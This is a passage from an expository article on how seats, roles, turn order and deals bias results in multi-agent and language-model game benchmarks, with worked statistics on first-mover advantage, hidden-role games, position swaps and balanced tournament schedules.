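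Cooperation can arise in the same way. In the study's other game, two wolves hunted a prey, and when one caught it, both received a reward if the other was nearby. The wolves learned to hunt together more often when the reward for a joint capture was larger, or when they could share it from further away.

A learner's surroundings also include the other agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for groups of agents, includes a bot that often invades its neighbours' territory. The bot was never rewarded for aggression, but it became aggressive while training alongside agents that received extra reward for "zapping" others. Its game generates a new maze for every episode, so agents can't do well just by memorising one layout.

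An agent can therefore have an aggressive disposition that came from the map it trained on. Someone predicting what the agent will do next mainly needs to know about the disposition, but someone comparing two learning algorithms needs to know where it came from. An algorithm that trained among scarce apples may look more aggressive than one that trained among plentiful apples, even if each would have learned the other's behaviour on the other's map. A fair comparison requires training both algorithms on the same maps.

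### A shared habit that hid the network

Copies of one agent also share its habits, which can make the environment look less important than it is. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of 16 language-model agents search for the highest point of a hidden landscape. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose a cell on a 101 by 101 grid and received a payoff between 0 and 100. Before choosing, each agent saw its own earlier results and those of its three neighbours in a fixed communication network.

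The experiment compared eight networks in which every agent had three neighbours, but the average shortest path between two agents ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links. Good finds can spread faster when the paths are short. In a 2012 experiment with human players on the same networks, Mason and Watts found that groups with shorter paths earned more.

The agents were all copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had the same instructions. They played 480 games, covering 20 landscapes at each of three levels of difficulty on each network. The shape of the network made no clear difference. The average payoff fell by 0.41 points for each extra link in the average path, but the standard error was 0.82.

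This may be because the agents chose the exact centre of the grid, (50, 50), as their first move in 7,677 of 7,680 cases. Sixteen agents therefore learned the payoff of one cell when they could have learned 16, and a fast network could not help them until they had something new to share.

He and colleagues ran another 480 games on the same landscapes after adding one sentence that told the agents to pick their first cell at random. This time the payoff fell by 1.37 points per link, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (standard error 0.46, p = 0.003). The extra sentence also raised the average payoff by 9.44 points, whereas the best and worst networks differed by less than 3. Depending on the difficulty, groups found a payoff of at least 99 in 25% to 54% of games with the default instructions and in 62% to 76% with random first moves.

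This fits the idea that a shared habit had masked the effect of the network, but does not establish it. One slope is statistically significant and the other is not, but that does not show that the slopes differ. The gap between them is 0.96, with a standard error of √(0.82² + 0.46²) = 0.94 if we treat the two sets of games as independent, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also averaged the games for each network and difficulty level, which removes much of the noise from the landscapes. This gives a gap of about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Two statistical search programs whose agents started from scattered cells earned about one point less per extra link on the same networks, which offers some further support.

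The agents' imitation of one another also limited the network's effect. Under the random start, an agent's later choices fell within three units of a neighbour's previous choice 86% of the time, compared with 54% for the human players. By the last round the agents had nearly all gathered in one place, and the network no longer had any visible effect on their payoffs. The study used only one model and, apart from the added sentence, one set of instructions, so other models may not share these habits. Still, an experimenter who finds that a map makes no difference to a group of copies should check whether the copies are all doing the same thing.

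### Using equal players to repair unfair levels

Game designers use the identical-agents baseline to find and correct unfair levels. They often avoid unfairness by making the two halves of a map mirror each other, but this limits the kinds of level they can offer. *Simulation-Driven Balancing of Competitive Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (Rupp, Eberhardinger and Eckert, 2025) describes a way to balance asymmetric levels automatically.

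The test game has two players on a six-by-six grid of tiles. A player wins by collecting five units of food or by outliving the other. Rocks and water block movement. Both players follow the same script, walking to the nearest food, or to the nearest water when their water supply runs low. One program generates a level, and a second swaps pairs of tiles to try to balance it. After each swap, the scripted players play the level 14 times. If *w* is the first player's win rate, the imbalance is |*w* − 0.5|. The second program is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the reduction in imbalance after each swap, plus a bonus for reaching zero.

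Of 1,000 generated levels, 13.6% were balanced from the start, while in 26.6% the layout alone decided the result, with one player winning every game. The best version of the repair program balanced 68.0% of the levels that had started out unbalanced. Sometimes it needed only one swap. In one level that the same player had always won, the program moved a rock to block a path to the food, and the two players then won equally often. The program swapped food with rock especially often, which can move a resource and open or close a route at the same time. Rupp and Eckert (2025), in *Level the Level*, later simplified the program's choices and balanced 89.7% of the unbalanced levels in a set of 500. A simpler search, which tried random swaps and undid the harmful ones, balanced 59.6%.

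Fourteen games is a small sample for judging whether a level is fair. If each game were an independent coin toss with no draws, a fair level would give each player seven wins only 21% of the time. A level that one player wins 60% of the time would do so 16% of the time, so an even split would barely distinguish the two. The real figures will differ because the games are not coin tosses and some end in draws, but a program that keeps swapping tiles until the wins are even will sometimes stop at an unfair level that came out even by chance.

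In *RuleSmith* (2026), copies of a language model played both sides of a small strategy game while a search program adjusted the rules. One version of the search reduced the measured imbalance to zero during tuning, but in 300 fresh games under the rules it had chosen, one side won 57.7%. Designers therefore need to test a repaired level or set of rules on games that were not used in the repair.

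A level can also be bad even when win rates are equal. Rupp and Eckert found that their program sometimes cut both players off from the food, so both had a win rate of zero.

The program also balanced levels for unequal players. When one player could move only every second turn, it balanced 56.5% of the unbalanced levels. On one level, it put an obstacle between the players so that the faster one could not take the slower one's food. Someone who saw only the even results on that level might think the players were equally able, although the layout was making up for a large difference between them.

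The main experiment in *RuleSmith* shows the same thing with language models. The two sides in its game are the Empire, which has farmers and soldiers, and the Nomads, which have fast cavalry. Under the default rules, the Empire won 11.3% of 300 games between copies of one model. The search program then adjusted 12 numbers, such as the health of a soldier and the cost of a new unit, after which the Empire won 47.6% of 500 games. *RuleSmith* also tuned the rules separately for different pairings of a large and a small version of the model, then tested each set of rules with the other pairings. The table gives the Empire's wins in 100 games for two of these sets.

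| Players in the test | Rules tuned for two large models | Rules tuned for a large Empire and small Nomads |
|---|---|---|
| Large Empire, large Nomads | 51 | 29 |
| Small Empire, small Nomads | 53 | 37 |
| Large Empire, small Nomads | 81 | 52 |
| Small Empire, large Nomads | 24 | 6 |

The rules tuned with two large models were also about fair for two small ones. When a large model played a small one under these rules, the large one won 81 games as the Empire and 76 as the Nomads, so its advantage showed in both roles. Under the rules tuned for unequal models, the large model won only 52 games as the Empire against the small one. Anyone who did not know how the researchers had chosen the rules would miss the difference in strength, because the score was nearly even.

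Balance found with one kind of player sometimes carries over to others. Rules that *RuleSmith* tuned with one family of models gave an exactly even split when a model from another family played both sides. In 60 games among three people, the Empire won 53%. This is encouraging, but so few games could not have revealed a moderate advantage for either side.

In *It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (2024), Rupp, Puddu and colleagues asked people to play levels against a scripted opponent before and after automatic balancing, and collected 71 complete responses. In most of the levels, people found that food, water or freedom of movement had become fairer, but not in every respect. In one level, for example, they found the opponent's food supply slightly less fair. The study did not compare win rates, so we can't use it to determine whether the levels were fair in the sense measured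 with scripts. Rupp and colleagues also point out that people change their strategy when they replay a level, while scripts always play the same way. A level that is fair to two beginners may therefore stop being fair once they have learned how to use it.

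## How much do roles and turn order decide?

Seats can be unequal even when there is no map. In chess, one player moves first. In Werewolf, only a few players know who the werewolves are. In a sale, only the seller knows the lowest price they will accept, and in a wargame one player's goal may be easier than another's. These differences often occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Borah's "king", for instance, could take the whole fund and also moved last, so we can't tell from that experiment how much moving last mattered.

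### Moving first

For a few games, mathematicians have worked out what the first move is worth under perfect play. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, in which 39 language models play ten games. These include a version of Connect Four, where the first player can always force a win, and checkers, where perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. But a model that doesn't know the winning moves in Connect Four may gain little from going first.

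For unsolved games, we have to estimate the effect of turn order from game records. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of a board with a chain of stones, without seeing the opponent's stones. The first player won 61.6% of 2,424 games between models. That advantage is too large to be explained by chance, which would typically shift the figure by only about one percentage point.

We can compare it with differences in skill by using the Elo scale, on which a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

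1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A score of 61.6% corresponds to a gap of 82 points. In the contest's overall ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led the second-placed model, Gemini 4 Argon, by 63 points. Moving first in Dark Hex was therefore worth slightly more than the average gap between the best model and the second best.

The first-mover advantage is probably larger between equal players. If a strong model and a weak one play twice, once in each order, the strong one will usually win both games, so the first player will have won exactly half. If half of the 2,424 games had been mismatches like this, the first player would have had to win 73.2% of the others to reach 61.6% overall. A first-mover win rate from a mixed group of players therefore tends to understate the advantage of moving first in a close match.

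Some rules are meant to offset the advantage of moving first. In the contest's word-guessing game, the team that starts has to find nine words and the other team eight. The organisers still alternate the starting team, which is sensible, because one extra word may be too large or too small a handicap for a particular pair of models.

### Models that prefer to go second

Turn order can strongly affect particular models even when its average effect is small. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, tested 12 models in three small strategy games. In one game, one player placed soldiers to stop demons sent by the other. Each model faced the same three opponents and played in both move orders.

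Most models' win rates differed by no more than about five percentage points between moving first and moving second. Gemini-2-Flash's win rate was 13.2 points higher when it moved first, while ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower and Qwen-Max's was 16.7 points lower. The seat effect was therefore small, but some interactions between seat and model were large.

An interaction of this size can reverse a ranking. Gemini-2-Flash and Qwen-Max had similar overall win rates. The results below assume that each played equally often in both orders.

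| | moving first | moving second | overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 41.0% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 22.2% | 38.9% | 30.5% |

Gemini-2-Flash would lead by 19 points in a test where every model moved first, but Qwen-Max would lead by 11 points if every model moved second.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study's 4,320 rounds come to 360 per model, or 180 in each order. If the rounds were independent, the gap between a model's two win rates would have a standard error of about 5 points. Most models' gaps were roughly that size, and ChatGPT-4o's was about four times as large. But the models played in runs of five rounds, and a model could keep the same plan throughout a run. In the extreme case where all five rounds always had the same result, the standard error would be about 12 points. The evidence that ChatGPT-4o wins more often when moving second would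 then be only suggestive, and Gemini-2-Flash's higher win rate when moving first could easily be chance.

### Opening a debate

In debates between language models, the advantage of going first appears larger and more consistent. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) simulated thousands of debates on controversial topics, using the same model for both speakers. Each speaker tried to convince the other, and the debate ended when they agreed. Their main question was how abusive language affected the length of a debate, but they also recorded how often the opening speaker won.

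| Model | opener won when arguing for | opener won when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (405B) | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 57.8% | 62.3% |

The two sides took turns opening the debates, so we can separate the effect of opening from the effect of the side. With GPT-OSS, the speaker in favour won 66.3% of the debates that it opened and 33.7% of those that its opponent opened. These average 50%, so neither side had an advantage, but opening raised a speaker's win rate by about 33 percentage points. With Mistral, opening raised the win rate by about 20 points, and the side against the motion won 52% of the time on average.

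Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the second speaker gives way because training has made models too ready to agree. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Part of the advantage may come from the format, since the opener has nothing to concede to on its first turn, and the second speaker therefore gets the first chance to give in. Suppose that from then on each speaker has the same probability *c* of conceding on its turn. The opener wins if the second speaker concedes at once, or if both hold out for a turn and the second speaker then concedes, and so on:

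*c* + *c*(1 − *c*)² + *c*(1 − *c*)⁴ + … = 1/(2 − *c*)

Without abusive language, GPT-OSS's debates lasted 7.7 turns on average, which implies that *c* is about 15%. With that value, the opener would win 54% of debates, but it actually won 66%. This suggests that the order of concessions does not fully explain the opener's advantage, though the estimate is rough because the real debates varied much less in length than this model predicts.

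### The informed minority

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Mafia, a small team knows who is on which side, while a larger team has more votes but has to work out the sides. These advantages need not cancel out, so each side has its own *base win rate*, which is its average win rate across the players in question.

A very simple game shows what can affect this rate. In *Carrot Parsnip*, a game designed for testing language models, one of five players is secretly the Parsnip and the others are Carrots. After three rounds of discussion, everyone votes, and a player with three or more votes is eliminated. The Carrots win if they eliminate the Parsnip. If all five players vote at random, and may vote for themselves, the probability that the Parsnip gets at least three votes is

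10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

If the Carrots instead all vote for the same randomly chosen player, they catch the Parsnip 20% of the time. Their win rate more than triples, although they are no better at detecting a liar. To measure detection, a tester should therefore compare the Carrots' win rate with that of a group whose members all vote for the same random player.

Base rates are easier to estimate from results in larger games. Clocktower Radio, a website where language models play eight-player games of Blood on the Clocktower, had recorded 1,322 games by spring 2026. The good team won 790 of them (60%) and the evil team 532 (40%). One model controls each team. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, every match consists of two games, and the models swap teams for the second. The software also shuffles the order of play in each phase so that no player benefits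 from always speaking first or last.

If the models did not swap teams, a pooled win rate would partly reflect which roles a model got, just as uneven seating distorted the averages in the North and South example. Dealing roles at random to individual players does not give both roles equal weight either. If a quarter of the players are evil, a model in a random seat will be good in three games out of four, so its pooled win rate will mostly measure how well it plays on the good team. On Clocktower Radio, DeepSeek V3.2 won 13% of its games as good and 37% as evil, while GPT-5 mini, on a low reasoning setting, won 23% in both roles. DeepSeek leads by 25% to 23% if both roles count equally, but trails by 19% to 23% if good counts three times as much as evil.

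Base rates also depend on the players. The 20 highest-rated models on Clocktower Radio won, on average, 23 percentage points more often as good than as evil. The five lowest-rated models did about equally well in both roles. This may be partly because models that lose most of their games have little room for a large gap, but a weak good team also has more opportunities to waste its advantages. For example, evil wins at once if the players execute the Saint, a good character. This happened 61 times and could account for up to 11% of evil's wins.

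Even a programming error can change the rates. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records an April fix for errors in handling poisoned Saints and Mayors that had caused some games to end wrongly. It is therefore best to take base rates from the same version of the game and a similar group of players, rather than from the published rules or human results.

### A 430-point lead

Patel's separate benchmark, built in November 2026 and described earlier for its elaborate deceptions, uses the same game as Clocktower Radio. In 386 games, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. By the formula above, Astra should win about 92% of games between them.

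The roles could have produced this lead if the schedule did not balance them. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article about Patel's results, describes the schedule as a round robin with additional rounds for newer models. A round robin ensures that the models all meet, but it balances the roles only if both models in each pair play each side equally often.

If good wins 60% of games between equal models, playing good is worth about 70 Elo points. Even in the extreme case where Astra had always been good and Opus 4.6 always evil, removing those 70 points would leave Astra with a lead of 360, and it would still win 89% of games if neither model had a role advantage. If good won 75% of games between equal models, the role would be worth 191 points, and Astra would still win 80% after the same correction. The roles therefore can't account for most of the lead,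 but they could reverse the order of two models only 50 points apart.

The software around the models may matter more. Blanco reports that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points behind Opus 4.6. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 (1678 ± 55 to 1636 ± 77), even on a low reasoning setting, possibly because the site makes every model condense its memories of the game and write out several explanations of what might be going on. According to the site, performance improved across the board when it added the second requirement, which may have helped some models more than others.

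Both benchmarks also fill each team with copies of one model, so the ratings measure how well a model plays with copies of itself. Copies may predict each other's plans more easily, so the ratings may not show how well one copy of Astra would do on a team of different models.

### Buyers, sellers and first offers

Bargaining can combine unequal information, unequal roles and turn order. Even for two perfectly rational and selfish players, the value of making the first offer depends heavily on the rules. Suppose they take turns proposing how to divide 100 points. The total shrinks by 20% after each refusal, and both players get nothing if the last offer is refused.

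| Offers allowed | first proposer gets |
|---|---|
| one | 100 |
| two | 20 |
| three | 84 |
| no limit | 56 |

With one offer, the other player can only accept or get nothing. With two, the second player can refuse and then demand all of the remaining 80 points, so the first proposer has to offer 80. With three, the first proposer could demand all 64 points left in the last round. The second player would have to offer 64 out of 80 in the second round and would keep 16, so an offer of 16 is enough in the first. Without a limit, every proposer is in the same position and keeps the same share *x*. The other player accepts 0.8*x*, because waiting to propose would be worth that much, so *x* = 1 − 0.8*x*, and *x* is about 56%.

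A deadline can favour either player, depending on who makes the last offer. Real players are less predictable, because they may refuse an insulting offer even when refusing leaves them worse off.

Plomecka and colleagues' contest includes a bargaining game, in which they expect the first proposer to have a small advantage. Two models divide a pool of books, hats and basketballs. Each has its own private values for the items, and both score zero if they fail to agree before the turn limit. These values can matter more than who proposes first. Suppose the pool contains one book and three basketballs. Player A values the book at 10 and the balls at nothing, while player B values the book at 4 and each ball at 2. The obvious deal gives A the book and B the balls, so A gets 10 points and B gets only 6, even though B bargained well.

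The scoring rule can make this worse. To rank the models, the contest converts every game into a win, a draw or a loss. If the higher score counts as a win, B loses by accepting the obvious deal and draws by refusing it, although refusing leaves both players with nothing. To get a high rating, a model would have to refuse deals that would earn it points. A better measure of skill would compare a model's points with those of other models given the same values.

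In a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, the seller usually names a price first. If this always happens, the effect of being the seller is completely confounded with the effect of making the first offer. An experimenter can separate the two effects by letting each role open half the negotiations, as in the debates.

For example, suppose a seller would accept anything above $40 and a buyer would pay up to $100. A price of $70 would give each of them a gain of $30. When copies of one model play each other, they settle on $82 on average if the seller opens and $74 if the buyer opens. The average over both orders is $78, which is $8 above the even split, so being the seller is worth $8 to this model. Opening shifts the price by $4 in the opener's favor. If another model plays the seller against the first one and gets $80 on average over both orders, it does only $2 better than the first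 model did as seller, although its gain of $40 is twice the buyer's.

### Good liars and good detectives

Reporting results by role can reveal strengths that a pooled score hides. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* presents a Werewolf benchmark in which each of seven language models played ten matches against every other. Each model gets an overall Elo rating and separate ratings as a wolf and as a villager.

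Ratings like these are useful for comparing models in the same role. Comparing one model's two ratings with each other is riskier, because wolves and villagers have different tasks and may have different base rates. Nearly every model on Clocktower Radio won more often on the good team, but this does not mean that those models are better at detecting lies than at telling them.

It is fairer to compare each agent with the average for its role. DeepSeek V3.2 won 37% of its games as evil, close to the average of 40%, but only 13% as good, far below the average of 60%. Because the teams swapped sides, it faced the same opponents in both roles. DeepSeek seems to be about average at deceiving others but very poor at detecting deception, a difference that can't be seen from its rating, the second lowest of 25. It played just 30 games in each role, but such a large shortfall as good is unlikely to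 be due to chance alone.

Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the site's two leaders, had almost the same rating. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, compared with 88% and 58% for MiMo. This suggests that Kimi is better at deceiving and MiMo at detecting deception, but the evidence is weaker here because Kimi played only 34 games in each role and MiMo only 26, so a difference of this size could be chance. Splitting results by role also halves the number of games behind each win rate, so a benchmark needs more games to support claims about lying or detection than an overall ranking.

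According to Blanco, OpenAI's models lead because of how they play as good, where they are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. As evil, Anthropic's models are almost level with them. If Blanco is right, the ranking reflects which company's models are hard to fool more than which are good at fooling others, though Patel's title, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, might suggest that the winner is the best liar.

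Winning also takes more than the skill a role is best known for. The good team has to share information and vote together, and the evil team has to choose its victims well. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, therefore measures how accurately players identify one another's roles as well as how often they win. It also tested two reasoning aids, step-by-step prompting and an internal memory. Neither improved the models' play, and win rates for the fascists, the game's secret minority, were up to 23.2% lower with these aids.

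## What does swapping positions achieve?

If one seat is better than another, two agents can play a match and then replay it with their seats exchanged. This *position swap* gives each agent the better seat once. One replay covers both ways of seating two agents, but seven agents can be seated in thousands of ways, and the choice of which seatings to play affects what we can learn from the results.

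### Why the seat effect cancels

Let *d* be agent A's advantage in skill over agent B, and let *p* be the advantage of the North seat over the South seat. Leaving out chance, A's margin over B is

A in North, B in South: *d* + *p*

A in South, B in North: *d* − *p*

Averaging the two margins cancels the seat effect and leaves *d*. Half the difference between them is *p*, so the same two games also measure the seat effect. In the earlier example, A's margins were 40 points in North and −20 in South, so *d* = 10 and *p* = 30.

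The margins were the same in the second version of that example, where A was especially suited to North and B to South. Someone who recorded only the margins would miss that the agents suit different seats, although the separate scores would show it.

Chance still affects the average margin after a swap. If the margin varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 50 swapped pairs (100 games) has a standard error of 30/√100 = 3 points. Drawing lots for the seats before each game would also give the right answer in the long run, but each game would randomly add or subtract North's 30 points. This would raise the standard deviation to √(30² + 30²) ≈ 42 points, and the organisers would need twice as many games for the same precision.

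Swapping positions improves precision much less when chance affects the result far more than the seat does. In the silent Diplomacy games that Burton counted, the differences between the countries' win rates account for less than 1% of the variance in whether a player wins. Balancing the seats would therefore make the estimate of an agent's overall win rate barely more precise than assigning seats at random would. It would still guarantee that every agent plays every country, and it would protect against an allocation that is less random than the organisers believe.

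### France against Austria

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, tested DORA, a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself, on both sides of a two-player version of Diplomacy. In this version, France and Austria fight over the usual map under the usual rules. DORA played 13 games as each country against top human players of the version from webDiplomacy.

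| | as Austria | as France | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100% | 73% ± 12 | 87% ± 6 |

Testing DORA only as Austria would have shown a program that never lost, while testing it only as France would have left some doubt about whether it was better than its opponents, because its 73% score there is less than two standard errors above an even score.

France is the harder side to play. Bakhtin and colleagues often saw it win only about a third of games between programs of similar strength. They also used a statistical method to remove some of the luck from the scores, which reduced DORA's average to 66% as France and 78% overall. These two averages imply about 90% as Austria.

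We can use the Elo formula to check whether DORA's scores as France and Austria imply similar strength. If equal players win a third of their games as France, playing France is a handicap of about 120 points. DORA's 66% as France corresponds to a lead of 115 points, so it was about 235 points stronger than its opponents after adding back the handicap. Its 90% as Austria corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, or 260 after subtracting the advantage of playing Austria. The two estimates are close, although the scores are 24 percentage points apart. With so few games, the agreement may be partly luck, but DORA does not seem to have been much better suited to one side than the other.

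Even though DORA played both sides, its result still depended on its opponents. A program trained specifically to exploit DORA's weaknesses won 90.5% of its games against DORA, or 85.8% when DORA searched more widely for good moves during play.

### Seating seven agents

Seven agents can fill the seven countries in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways. Playing every arrangement would fully balance the placements, including which agents are next to each other, but few organisers could run that many games.

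The balanced schedule that needs the fewest games is a *Latin square*, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. Here the rows are games, the columns are countries and the symbols are agents. An easy way to make one is to move every agent along one seat after each game. After seven games, each agent has played each country once, so no agent's average benefits from a better set of countries.

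The neighbours are less well balanced. If the countries are numbered alphabetically from 0 for Austria to 6 for Turkey, and agent 1 starts one seat after agent 0, it stays one seat after agent 0 in every game. The two play England and France in one game and Russia and Turkey in another, but never Austria and Italy. By Calhamer's count of which countries border each other, agents 0 and 1 are neighbours in five of the seven games, while agents 0 and 3 are neighbours in only three. An agent could do badly in such a schedule just because it kept starting beside the strongest player.

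A schedule of 42 games solves this problem. Number the agents from 0 to 6 as well, and seat them by the rule

seat = *a* × agent + *b* (mod 7)

where "mod 7" means taking the remainder after division by 7. Each game uses one value of *a* from 1 to 6 and one value of *b* from 0 to 6, which makes 6 × 7 = 42 games. The seven games with *a* = 1 are the simple rotation. The game with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 looks like this:

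| Agent | 3 × agent + 2 | Seat | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | France |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | Russia |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | England |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | Italy |
| 4 | 14 | 0 | Austria |
| 5 | 17 | 3 | Germany |
| 6 | 20 | 6 | Turkey |

Over the 42 games, every ordered pair of agents occupies every ordered pair of seats exactly once. To prove this, take any two different agents *x* and *y* and any two different seats *s* and *t*. A game that puts *x* in *s* and *y* in *t* must satisfy

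*ax* + *b* = *s* and *ay* + *b* = *t* (mod 7)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *a*(*x* − *y*) = *s* − *t* (mod 7), where neither difference is zero. Because 7 is prime, multiplying the numbers 1 to 6 by *x* − *y* gives the remainders 1 to 6 in some order, so exactly one value of *a* works. The first equation then determines *b*. No two agents in a game get the same seat, also because 7 is prime.

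For example, suppose we want the game in which agent 2 plays Turkey (seat 6) and agent 5 plays Italy (seat 4). Then *a* × (2 − 5) = 6 − 4 (mod 7), or −3*a* = 2 (mod 7). The solution is *a* = 4, because −12 and 2 differ by 14, a multiple of 7. This gives *b* = 6 − 4 × 2 = −2, which is 5 (mod 7).

Each agent plays each country six times, and any two agents are neighbours in 24 of the 42 games. Groups of three are still unbalanced. Three agents can occupy three countries in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways, and the schedule includes only a fifth of them, so some pairs of agents may get more chances than others to join forces against a weak third.

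The rule also requires a prime number of seats. With six seats, *a* = 2 would put agents 0 and 3 in the same seat, and mathematicians have proved that no 30-game schedule for six players can achieve what the rule does.

A schedule of 42 games is also too short to average out chance. If an average agent wins one game in seven, its win rate over the schedule has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, so an agent that wins 20% of the time in the long run could easily look average. Playing the whole schedule ten times would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points.

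### One newcomer among six copies

The 42-game schedule is for *mixed tables*, where seven different agents play together. If one tested agent instead plays with six copies of a baseline agent, seven games are enough to balance the seats completely, because it makes no difference which copy sits where.

Testing an agent against six copies of the same opponent estimates how well it would do if it joined a population made up only of that opponent. Every tested agent faces the same opponents, so the comparison is easy to interpret. Mixed tables estimate how well an agent does among the other entrants, and the ranking can change when a new one joins. For example, an aggressive newcomer might ruin its neighbours and so help an agent on the far side of the map win.

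Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a version of DORA for the usual seven-player game without messages, and tested it both as the newcomer and as the six copies. They compared it with a second DORA trained from a different random start, a hybrid that learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. Equally good and compatible agents would average 14.3% on the sum-of-squares score.

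| First agent | Second agent | First among six of the second | Second among six of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA | second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| Hybrid | DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |

DORA looks slightly below average if judged only by its 11.0% among six SearchBots, but far better than SearchBot if judged by SearchBot's 1.1% in the reverse test. The two DORAs also did badly as newcomers, even though the same method produced both. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the need for coordination. A supporting order has to match the attack exactly, so players who share habits about who attacks and who supports have an advantage over a newcomer with different habits.

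A low score among six copies can therefore mean that the agent is weak or that it does not know the conventions the copies share. Testing each agent among six copies of the other helps to tell these apart. The hybrid beat SearchBot in both tests, which is good evidence that it was the stronger agent. The hybrid and DORA each failed among copies of the other, so their scores do not show which was better.

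### Playing the same cards again

In card games, the deal can matter more than the seat. Duplicate bridge controls for this by having several tables play identical hands. Each pair's score depends on how its result compares with those of other pairs who held the same cards, so a pair with poor cards can come first by losing less than the others.

Computer poker combined this idea with a position swap. In *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, Littman and Zinkevich describe matches of 1,000 hands between two programs. Each match was replayed with the same cards and the seats reversed, so each program played the hands its opponent had held. Suppose A wins 40 chips with the better cards, and B wins 30 with the same cards in the replay. A gains 10 chips overall, although each program had the good cards once. The organisers reset the programs after every match so that neither could remember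 the cards.

Swapping positions removed much of the luck, but results still depended on the opponent. BluffBot beat Monash BPP, Monash BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot, each by more than six times the estimated error, so no single ranking is consistent with all three results.

A full duplicate match replays every deal for every possible seating. Davidson, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Baseline*, point out that this takes two games for two players but 720 for six. People also remember hands they have already played. The International Federation of Poker tried to avoid both problems at a six-player event by using teams of six and comparing the average winnings of each team. The organisers had to arrange 432 decks in advance, for 72 hands at each of six tables. When someone turned over a card too early at one table, the organisers had to discard that hand at all six. The method also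 measures the skill of a team rather than of any one person.

Davidson and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which resembles the identical-agents baseline. Copies of a computer program replay each deal once, and their results show roughly what each seat and hand were worth. The player's estimated winnings are then

own winnings − *c* × the program's winnings in the same seat

If the program won 30 chips with certain cards and a person won 35 with them, the person gets credit for 5 chips when *c* = 1. Analysts can choose the value of *c* that leaves the least noise. With that value, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of winnings. If ρ is 0.8, 36% of the variance remains, so the players need only about a third as many hands.

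The program doesn't need to be very good, as long as the game is zero-sum and each player is equally likely to get each seat. The amounts subtracted then average zero over many deals, so they don't favour anyone. In three-player computer poker, this method removed more noise than the best existing techniques. It also works for people, who only have to play each hand once.

Swapping seats cannot make up for a lack of fresh deals. The organisers of the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition ran extra matches to separate the top four programs. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, later announced that an error in the random seeds had made all the extra matches use the same sequence of cards. Despite the many results, the organisers had, in a sense, an "effective sample size of two". A program that happened to play those hands well would have done so in match after match. The organisers ran new matches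 and corrected the ranking.

### What competitions do now

Two-player contests usually have the players swap seats. Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where language models play games against each other, opened in August 2025 with two kinds of chess competition. One was a knockout. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match lasted up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. A match could therefore end after three games, and one model would then have played White more often than the other.

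The platform based its ranking on a separate contest in which every model played every other. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches per pair, but the organisers later gave the number as 40 or more, in a statement quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). According to a blog post, *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), each model played every opponent 20 times as White and 20 times as Black. This would be a proper swap, but the post is a weak source, as it gives o3 a human-equivalent rating of 2,500, whereas Chessdom gives 1,686.

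Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) says that models have to succeed as both villagers and werewolves, but does not say whether they play each role equally often.

The rules of other two-player contests are more explicit. According to AIcrowd's *Final Tournament Format, Scoring and Tie-Breaks*, each match in its chess final consisted of 40 games, with colours alternating so that each agent had White 20 times. On the ladder for Johns Hopkins APL's *Reconnaissance Blind Chess*, a version of chess with hidden pieces, the server alternates colours within each pairing. This matters because a bot could otherwise have White in half its games overall but mostly against weak opponents. In the strategy-game benchmark of Yuan and colleagues, models alternated between attack and defence and played in both move orders.

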